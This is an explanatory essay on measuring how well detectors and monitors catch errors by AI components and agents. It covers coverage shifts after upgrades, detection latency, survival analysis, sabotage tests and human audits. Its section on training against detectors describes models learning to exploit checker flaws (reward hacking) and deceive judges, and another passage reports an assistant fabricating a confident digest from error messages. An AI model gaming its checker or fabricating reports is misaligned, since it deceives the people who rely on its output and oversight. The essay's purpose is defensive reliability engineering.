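An upgrade changes the mix of errors. Take the component that drafts maintenance reports, whose detectors caught 95 percent of slips, 70 percent of invented sources and 10 percent of misread instructions. Suppose it writes 100,000 reports a year and makes 2,000 dangerous errors. Two possible upgrades each remove nine tenths of the slips, but upgrade B also misreads slightly more instructions:

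| Dangerous errors per year | Old model | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented sources | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Misread instructions | 400 | 400 | 460 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| Missed by the detectors | 590 | 545 | 599 |
| Coverage | 70.5% | 50.5% | 48.4% |

With upgrade A, the harmless case, coverage falls by 20 points, yet slightly fewer errors reach the technicians. With upgrade B, the model makes 42 percent fewer errors, but more of them reach the technicians. An engineer who still assumed the old coverage of 70.5 percent would expect about 325 undetected errors from A and 342 from B, and both estimates would be far too low.

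If e is the error rate and c the coverage, an upgrade reduces undetected errors only when

e(new) / e(old) < (1 − c(old)) / (1 − c(new))

For A, the right-hand side is 0.295/0.495, or about 0.60, and the error rate falls to 0.55 of its old value, so A passes. For B, the right-hand side is 0.57, but the error rate falls only to 0.58 of its old value, so B fails.

The ratios alone would mislead an assessor here. With no safe failures, the component's safe failure fraction equals its diagnostic coverage, so upgrade A would move it from SIL 1 to "not allowed" in the table for Type B devices.

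According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain in advance to help only if it corrects the component on some inputs and breaks it on none. A programmer who fixes one line of an ordinary program can at least aim for this. Retraining a language model can change its answer to any input, so its developers can't promise such an improvement.

### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues were the first to demonstrate that the harmful case can occur with a machine-learning component. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and paired it with an emergency-braking monitor that used no machine learning. The monitor tracked obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version, with the same monitor, through the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four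 traffic levels and four random seeds.

Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each run that crashed, with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds, and counted the crashes this prevented. The monitor could not cause a crash in this set-up, for example by braking needlessly in front of another car, so the results somewhat favour it.

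These are the results for versions 2 and 5, the two best drivers:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

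Version 5 was the better driver, but the car as a whole, including the monitor, crashed more often at every traffic level, with the average rate rising from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying version 5's own crash rate by the monitor's miss rate for version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low. Version 5 had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to step in, and the crashes it still caused were harder to prevent by braking.

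The increase at the base level is small enough to be chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Coverage can also fall when a driver gets worse. Version 3 drove worse than version 2 at every traffic level, and the monitor's coverage was lower too. From version 1 to version 5, coverage fell but the whole car became safer.

Terrosi and colleagues call their car "immature". Even version 5 crashed about every two to three kilometres without the monitor, and a roadworthy car might behave quite differently. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Because the effect can occur, a safety argument cannot assume constant coverage without evidence.

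### A robot that fails less visibly

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows the harmless case in a robot experiment and traces the cause more closely. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray and let go. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judged whether the task had succeeded from a picture taken by a low frontal camera. The study focused mainly on "hovers", failures in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor.

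In each training round, the arm made 100 attempts, and the researchers refitted its controller to the successful ones. The simulator decided which attempts had succeeded. The judge's verdicts played no part in training, so the arm could not learn to fool it. The researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds and compared the results with those of an untrained controller and of a control that they refitted to all attempts, successful or not:

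| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Judge's miss rate on hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training cut missed hovers by more than four fifths, although the judge's coverage of hovers fell from about 69 to 50 percent. The judge's miss rate therefore rose by about 19 points, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 28 points.

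The rim of the tray explains this. When the bottom of the cube is above the rim, the camera shows a gap and the failure is obvious. When it is lower, the rim can hide the gap. Training raised the share of hovers below the rim from 31 to 53 percent. Within each group, the judge performed much as before. It missed 86 percent of the low hovers before training and 90 percent after, and about 5 or 6 percent of the high ones both times. The same judge was therefore assessing a different mix of failures within a single failure mode. Engineers who kept a fixed detection rate for "hovers" and updated only the share of each mode would have missed the change.

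An earlier test with deliberately posed failures had not revealed the problem either. The judge made no mistakes in that test from this camera position, but all the hovers in it were above the rim. When the researchers later posed both high and low hovers in the same 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of the 160 high hovers and 148 of the 160 low ones.

In the refit-only control, refitting to all attempts left the success rate unchanged but raised the miss rate by 10 points, more than half of the total rise, so improvement was not the only cause. The untrained controller chose heights evenly across a range, while the refitted one drew them from a differently shaped distribution. The controller also used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so when it learned to release cubes lower, it probably also lowered the cubes it failed to release.

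This design detail may not carry over to other robots. Guan and colleagues note that a neural-network controller could lack the shared settings. They established the main result for only one judge, one task and one camera. Only 175 hovers out of 10,000 attempts remained after training, and they chose this protocol after seeing earlier results.

### Stronger language models and their errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on language models in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model check solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. Stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

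The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which a checker could notice, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. The two Qwen models come from the same company and may share some errors, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

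A fall in coverage from 68 to 17 percent raises the miss rate from 32 to 83 percent. By the rule above, fewer errors would go undetected only if the stronger model made less than 39 percent as many errors as the weaker one. In one test that used GPT-4o to filter answers, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B before filtering but only 2.5 points more accurate afterwards.

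Coverage varies similarly among agents that operate phone apps. *AndroidFlux* (2026) used one detector, built on Google's Gemini Flash, to find the first wrong step in the traces of six agents. The detector found 70 percent of the errors made by Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, but 38 percent of those made by the larger Mobile-Agent-v3-32B. The published precision and recall imply counts of 54 out of 77 and 17 out of 45, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *AndroidFlux* attributes the variation to weaker agents making more obvious errors. However, model size is a poor guide to coverage, as the detector found 57 percent of the errors made by another 32-billion-parameter agent and only 42 percent of those made by an 8-billion-parameter agent.

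The Gemini Flash checker also found only 44 percent of the errors made by an agent running on the same model. A single result is weak evidence, but Jin and colleagues also found that models judge their own errors leniently. An upgrade that leaves the agent and its checker running on the same model is therefore particularly suspect.

These studies compare different models, not successive versions of one product. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, come closer to testing a real upgrade. They gave models 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by a hidden flaw, such as a load that the beam could not carry. A model could answer "solved" or "cannot solve", so it served as its own detector of bad input. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30, and its successor, Opus 5, rejected 23. Even so, such an upgrade is not certain to improve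 coverage, because Opus 5 missed a flaw that Opus 4.8 had caught. On the 21 problems reserved for the main comparison, Opus 5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.8 had accepted and accepted one that Opus 4.8 had rejected.

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in its first three runs of the test, but only 12 in a run about a day later, with the same prompts and under the same model name. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the provider changed the model or whether its behaviour varies that much. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions of the problems, compared with 29 before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the drop.

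The answer format mattered as much as the model version. When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, rejections rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the valid problems with the new format, 19 instead of 24.

The way developers connect a model to its checker can also change how strict the checker is. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave language-model checkers correct solutions to examine. The checkers' false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower when their context already contained a finished round of finding and repairing an error than when it contained other material of the same length. A more lenient checker will probably also miss more errors.

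### Training a model against its detector

Coverage can fall much further if developers use the detector to train the model. Many language models learn by trying a task repeatedly and receiving a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts the output. If the checker wrongly accepts some outputs, training rewards those too.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while consistent errors are dangerous because the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model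 did not learn to exploit it. Another study in the review trained a model against a language-model judge whose scores were easily raised by the opening words of an argument. Eventually 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

Such a collapse is easy to notice, but a model that learns to write plausible wrong answers that its judge accepts would be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi warn that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, so they may understate how often a model in training produces errors the checker misses. Researchers have not yet measured this directly.

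Training a model against a test suite doesn't always widen the gaps in the suite's coverage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small code models on 250 programming tasks. One group received rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 100 per task. Many faulty programs passed the original tests, but the rate at which this happened stayed level over 400 training steps in two model families and fell in the third. The models already wrote the same faulty programs before this training. On new tasks, the models trained on the original tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than those trained on the larger set.

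However, coverage can fall even when the rate of accepted errors stays level. If a model makes fewer errors in total while the tests accept as many faulty programs as before, the tests catch a smaller share of the errors. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may find exploits that these could not.

A plant that buys its model from a large developer is unlikely to train it against the plant's own detectors. But engineers do something similar when they keep adjusting the prompt until the detectors stop raising flags. It is safer to adjust the prompt using separate checks, rather than the detectors that the safety argument relies on.

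### What to measure again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the component and its monitor together at every change to the component. How much work that takes depends on the change:

| Change | What engineers can keep | What they have to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, its prompt or its threshold | Stored outputs with known truth, error rate, mix of errors | Coverage and false alarm rate, by running the new detector on the stored outputs |
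| Model version | Test inputs and their correct answers | Error rate, mix of errors, coverage within each failure mode, false alarm rate |
| Prompt or answer format | The same | The same, and whether the detector still reads the right part of the answer |
| Tools or source documents | Test inputs, and those answers that the change doesn't affect | The same as for a new model, with a search for new failure modes |

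Detection latency should be remeasured after every change to an agent, because a new version may take more steps between an error and the next check. The effect of a flag should also be remeasured, unless the system blocks flagged outputs automatically, because models can respond very differently to the same warning.

Re-measurement takes little work when the correct answer depends only on the input. If the plant has already established the correct limit for each of 3,000 inspection reports, a script can mark the new model's entries overnight. Drafts of maintenance reports have no single correct text, so people have to judge the new drafts from scratch. In both cases, engineers should keep the test reports out of prompts and training data, or the new model may do better on them than it does in actual use.

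Providers can also change a hosted model without announcing it, so the plant should repeat a smaller test of both error detection and accuracy at regular intervals.

Engineers can detect a large fall in coverage with a moderate sample. If upgrade A has lowered coverage from 70.5 to 50.5 percent, they need about 40 of the new model's errors to have a four-in-five chance of noticing, and should find that many in 3,600 reports. Finding out whether the fall is harmless is much harder. Upgrades A and B differ by only 54 undetected errors in 100,000 reports, and engineers would have to judge more than a year's output to have the same chance of telling them apart.

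## Deployed systems and how long errors stay unnoticed

Whether an agent's detection latency is short enough depends on how soon an undetected error can do harm. Hardware safety engineers work out that time limit before they give a diagnostic any credit.

### The deadline for a diagnostic

IEC 61508 calls this limit the process safety time. It runs from a failure in the equipment, or in its ordinary control system, to the moment by which protective action must be complete to prevent the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives the rule for a protection system without redundancy:

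diagnostic test interval + fault reaction time < process safety time

The full test interval counts toward the response time because a fault may occur just after a test. If a vessel can burst 60 seconds after its pressure control fails, and the shutdown valve takes 10 seconds to close, a self-test every 40 seconds is frequent enough because the valve closes within 50 seconds of a detected fault. With a self-test every 55 seconds, the valve may not close until 65 seconds after the fault, which is too late even if the test detects 99 percent of faults. The interval matters less with a redundant channel, since the other channel can still close the valve.

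Brown (2000) explains in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* that the rule applies to safety functions in frequent or continuous use. According to Analog Devices, the standard also accepts a diagnostic for these functions if it runs more than 100 times as often as the function is needed.

The counterpart for road vehicles in ISO 26262 is the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distances, speeds, visibility and similar factors. The hazard begins when the score passes an agreed threshold.

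When an agent makes an error, it is usually hard to determine when the error began. The deadline for catching it is easier to determine, because it is the next action that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a sent message. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice at step 3, pays it at step 6 and writes a summary at step 7. A check of the summary is too late even if it takes only 20 milliseconds, because the agent has already paid. A model's review that takes 30 seconds is in time if it runs before step 6 and the system holds the payment until the review finishes.

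Holding the action until the check finishes prevents harm from occurring before the check is done, but it adds a delay. The system also needs a rule for when the reviewer never responds. Hardware engineers calculate the longest possible response time and use measurements only to see whether the calculation is plausible. Nobody can calculate such a maximum for a language model that runs as an online service, so the system should treat the lack of a response after a fixed time as a flag. Holding the action works for payments but not for a car that has to brake, because waiting is itself dangerous there.

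### Fast checks and late detection

Developers of monitors often report a check's run time as its latency. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control layer that compares each action an agent proposes with the true state of a cloud system and its policies. The layer adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds, and the paper cites a similar check that takes 53 milliseconds. Both checks run before the action, so whatever they flag can still be stopped.

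Neither figure is a detection latency, which is counted from when the error occurs. An agent might mistake a live database for a test copy and try to delete it twenty steps later. If the check blocks the deletion, the detection latency is twenty steps, even if the check took only milliseconds. The database is saved, but the agent may already have acted on the same mistake in ways that broke no policy.

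A fast check can also miss the error entirely. The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) take only microseconds per step. They learn the normal patterns of healthy runs from signals such as the model's uncertainty about each word. They initially detected 28 percent of cases in which an agent absorbed corrupted content, and adding a signal about the content raised this to 59 percent. The monitors missed the other 41 percent, so they put no upper limit on how long those errors can stay unnoticed.

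*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a language model that monitors another model's reasoning, checking each step while the other model continues. This adds at most about one step of delay. The monitor is instructed to judge only the current step and not to re-examine earlier ones, so if it does not flag an error almost immediately, it probably never will. Its average latency on the errors it catches will therefore be low regardless of its coverage.

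Some monitors try to raise the alarm before anything has gone wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use recorded runs to estimate how likely a system is to move from one state to another. Their monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. They tested it in seven dangerous scenarios in a driving simulator, with driving software that does not use a language model:

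| Threshold for staying safe | Warning before the violation | False alarm rate in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The researchers report a detection rate of 100 percent because every warning preceded the violation. But the earliest warnings come from a setting that also raises an alarm in every safe run. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the warnings came just 0.01, 0.34 and 0.77 seconds before the violation, and the check itself takes about 0.1 seconds. The researchers suggest running the monitor every 0.5 to 1 second to save computing time. At one-second intervals, only four of the seven scenarios, or 57 percent, would count under the timing rule.

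In simulated household tasks, where the agent did use a language model, the check took less than 50 milliseconds, and the response to an alarm mattered more. Without the monitor, 40.6 percent of runs were unsafe. Stopping the agent at each alarm cut this to 2.6 percent but also cut task completion from 59 percent to 10 percent. When the agent was warned and allowed to continue, 14.1 percent of runs were unsafe and it completed 48 percent of its tasks.

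### Tracing an error back to its start

The detector's log shows when it raised a flag, but someone has to work out afterwards when the error occurred.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for flights. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and returned to the airline's site at step 8. The latency is two steps, and the repair took three more. An analyst who counted the typing as the error would record a latency of one step.

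Such differences are common in longer traces. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs in full and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. For 88 of the runs, people had marked the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, a later one in 11 and an earlier one in 37, typically by three steps. The median distance from the first error to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, so measuring from the decisive step instead of the first error can change a latency estimate by about half.

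The errors typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and became visible much later. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that first errors come early, and warns that a monitor that checks only final success can't detect them until the run has failed. Yet in 68 of the 95 runs, the traces that Claude read contained something that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs.

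An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. None of these flags would earn credit under the timing rule, because the reaction never finished. This result is partly due to the sample, since Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, and a run in which an agent notices an error and fully corrects it may well succeed. They also had no human reviewers to check Claude's annotations.

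Automatic locators could make tracing cheaper, but they seldom find the exact step. Bi and colleagues compared their graph-based locator with two simpler uses of a language model as a judge. The table shows how often each found the marked step with three different underlying models and no access to the task's solution:

| Method | Automatically generated agent systems | Hand-built agent systems | Traces with planted errors |
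|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole trace at once | 17–27% | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Judge reads step by step | 15–34% | 16–24% | 1–18% |
| Graph-based locator | 25–37% | 22–26% | 30–35% |

The locator's best published result, 78 percent, counts any answer within three steps of the marked one as correct. The traces concerned typically have about ten steps, and a random guess in a ten-step trace would be that close 40 to 70 percent of the time, depending on where the marked step lies.

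Some misses occur because the locator looks for the error that best explains the outcome. With GPT-5.1, it often picked a later step in the same chain of events, and a latency measured from that step would be too short. The human labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 hand-built runs, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute 21 of these failures to another agent.

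The locator took from 25 seconds for a four-step trace to 750 seconds for a 120-step trace. This is fast enough to narrow the search after a failure, but a person should still confirm the starting points used to estimate latency.

### Errors whose detection is still pending

Even when the exact start of each error is known, averaging over detected errors underestimates latency because it leaves out the undetected ones. Duan and colleagues recorded 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop applications. Language models proposed the annotations and three researchers checked them. The agents corrected 725 of the errors themselves. For those 725, the median time from error to correction was two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on Online-Mind2Web tasks.

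These medians leave out the 678 errors that were still uncorrected when the trace ended. On OSWorld, the agents corrected 55 percent of their errors. If the uncorrected errors are assumed to last longer than all the corrected ones, the median duration for all errors is near the 91st percentile for corrected errors. The slowest correction took 78 steps. On Online-Mind2Web, the agents corrected only 33 percent of their errors, so the median is unknown because more than half of the errors lasted beyond the end of the trace.

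Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know that those patients survived at least that long, and survival analysis uses this partial information. An observation of this kind is called right-censored. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, calculates the share of errors still unnoticed after time t as

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over every time up to t at which someone noticed an error. At each such time, dᵢ is the number of errors noticed and nᵢ is the number still unnoticed and under observation just before then.

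Suppose engineers at the plant reread a random sample of last month's reports and find ten wrong pressure limits. The maintenance system's log records when each limit was entered and whether anyone corrected it. Technicians had noticed five of the errors after 1, 2, 2, 5 and 8 days. The other five had gone unnoticed for 3, 6, 10, 20 and 30 days when the engineers reread the reports.

| Days after entry | Unnoticed and under observation | Noticed | Share still unnoticed |
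|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 44% |

The share of errors still unnoticed first falls below half at eight days, so the median latency is eight days. The median for the five noticed errors alone is only two days. Ten errors are far too few for a precise estimate, but counting only noticed errors typically gives a lower median.

The method assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to how soon someone would have noticed the error. The date of the engineers' review meets this condition, but the end of an agent's trace may not, because an agent that is stuck on an error may stop and so end the trace.

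An irreversible action should count as a missed detection, not as the end of observation. Suppose an agent prepares ten wrong payments. The detectors flag three at the first step, and the agent sends five at the second. At the third, the detectors flag one of the remaining two, and the agent sends the other. The detectors stopped four of ten, so their coverage before the deadline is 40 percent. If the engineers treated the five sent payments as still pending, the formula would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent.

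The method can't account for errors that nobody has found, because nᵢ doesn't include them. The engineers knew about the five pending errors only because they had reread a random sample. If the plant had recorded only the errors that technicians noticed, every error in the data would have a detection date and nothing would seem to be missing. Statisticians call this truncation. It also distorts the latencies of recent errors, since an error made five days before the records end can appear only if someone finds it within five days. The random sample of unflagged outputs needed to estimate coverage also remedies this, except for errors that the reviewers miss too.

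### Silent failures in a production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports how long failures went unnoticed in Wu's own personal assistant, an agent system in daily use. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends messages and digests through WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks, from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

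In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in a file meant to hold notes for a language model. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent out as a routine digest. Wu fixed the main cause with a single operator that sent the error messages elsewhere.

Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabrications of this kind, and according to Wu these typically went unnoticed for hours to days. The 60-day case was an ordinary fault in which the operating system blocked backups to an external disk. It took so long to diagnose partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. The upper end of Wu's range is therefore a poor estimate of how long semantic errors go unnoticed.

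A person reading the output found about 70 percent of the silent failures, for example because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, and says this finds more than the automatic checks do. A daily review by a language model also found real problems, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a complete text had been cut off.

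Wu also examined whether the existing checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully prevented any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause was something nobody had thought to check. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the 15 incidents.

Wu's list excludes failures that a check caught early, because they never became silent incidents. A coverage figure would need to include those failures in its denominator, so the 0 of 15 does not mean that the checks had zero coverage. It does show that a large number of passing checks is weak evidence against a new kind of failure.

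The study covers one system, and Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the 70 percent. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. The latency data are truncated, rather than right-censored as Wu describes them, because the study has no record of failures that were still silent when it ended. The true latencies are therefore probably longer.

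### Sabotage tests of live guards

Wu's most useful finding for other operators is that 67 checks had done nothing for months. The program that ran them read one field of a configuration file to get their code, but the code was in another. It ran empty code each time, which produced no error, so every check passed.

Wu discovered this through a sabotage test, deliberately breaking a rule to see whether its check would react. A new check didn't react, and while looking for the reason, Wu found the other 67. Wu now tests every new check this way and then undoes the violation. These tests also exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

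A sabotage test uses fault injection to check whether a guard works at all. This is a narrower purpose than estimating coverage, so one error that the guard should certainly catch is enough. At the plant, engineers could create a fictitious vessel with a report that gives 16 bar and an entry that gives 19. The detectors should flag the entry, and no technician would use it.

The test should continue until the alarm reaches a person. During one outage of Wu's system, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours suppressed one, another only wrote a line in a log, and a restart program reported success without checking whether the restart had worked.

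Guards that break more often need more frequent tests. Suppose a guard with 60 percent coverage breaks at random about once a year, and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. Monthly tests leave it broken about 4 percent of the time, which lowers its average coverage to 58 percent. With yearly tests, it is broken 37 percent of the time and average coverage falls to 38 percent. Monthly testing is an easy choice because the tests cost little.

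### Human audits as proof tests

A periodic human audit works like a proof test, in that it limits how long each undetected error remains in effect.

Suppose a component makes 200 decisions a day, 1 percent of them are dangerously wrong, and the detectors catch 60 percent of those errors. Of the two dangerous errors a day, 0.8 get through. If a weekly audit finds and corrects everything, the number of live errors rises from zero to 5.6 between audits and averages 0.8 × 7/2, or 2.8. This is the same half-interval rule as for PFDavg, except that it gives a number of errors instead of a probability.

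Now suppose that each audit finds only half of the live errors. The other half carries over to the following week, so the total builds up until an audit removes as many errors as a week adds. That happens when there are 11.2 live errors before each audit and 5.6 after it. The average is 8.4, three times as many as with the complete audit. In general, if m errors get through each day, audits take place every T days, and each audit finds a share q of the live errors, then

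average number of live errors = m × T × (1/q − 1/2)

Auditing twice as often doesn't make up for missing half of the errors at each audit. An audit every three and a half days that finds half of the errors leaves 4.2 live on average, compared with 2.8 for a weekly audit that finds them all.

The formula assumes that auditors who miss an error one week have a fresh chance of finding it the next. This requires them to re-examine old decisions and be able to recognise errors they missed before. If they read only the latest week's decisions, they have one chance to find each error, and 0.4 errors a day stay in the system permanently, which adds up to 146 after a year. The same number accumulates if half of the errors are of a kind the auditors never recognise, such as a limit copied correctly from an outdated report.

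Hardware engineers know this problem as imperfect proof testing. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, note that faults a test can't reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless a real demand exposes them or an overhaul renews the system. exida gives an approximation that adds the two kinds of fault:

PFDavg ≈ C × λD × T/2 + (1 − C) × λD × M/2

Here C is the share of dangerous failures that the proof test can find, λD is the rate of dangerous failures, T is the test interval and M is the mission time, or how long the system is in service. Taking λD as 0.8 missed errors a day, C as one half and M as one year, the first term is 1.4 live errors and the second is 73. More frequent audits would reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the plant needs a different kind of audit, such as one that compares each report's date with that of the latest inspection.

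| Weekly audit | Average live errors in the first year |
|---|---|
| Finds every error | 2.8 |
| Finds a new random half of all live errors each time | about 8 |
| Gives each error one chance, or never finds half of them | about 74 |

An audit also has to find errors before anyone acts on them. The British safety regulator, HSE, states that proof testing is meant to find dangerous failures before a real demand exposes them, so tests should be considerably more frequent than demands. Suppose technicians use each pressure limit two days after the component enters it. A weekly audit then catches only the last two days' errors before they are used. Even if it finds every error, technicians will already have used four of the week's 5.6 wrong limits, and someone will have to reset those shutdowns. An equally thorough daily audit would find all of them in time. Neither audit is early enough for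 payments that go out within minutes, so those have to be checked before they are sent.
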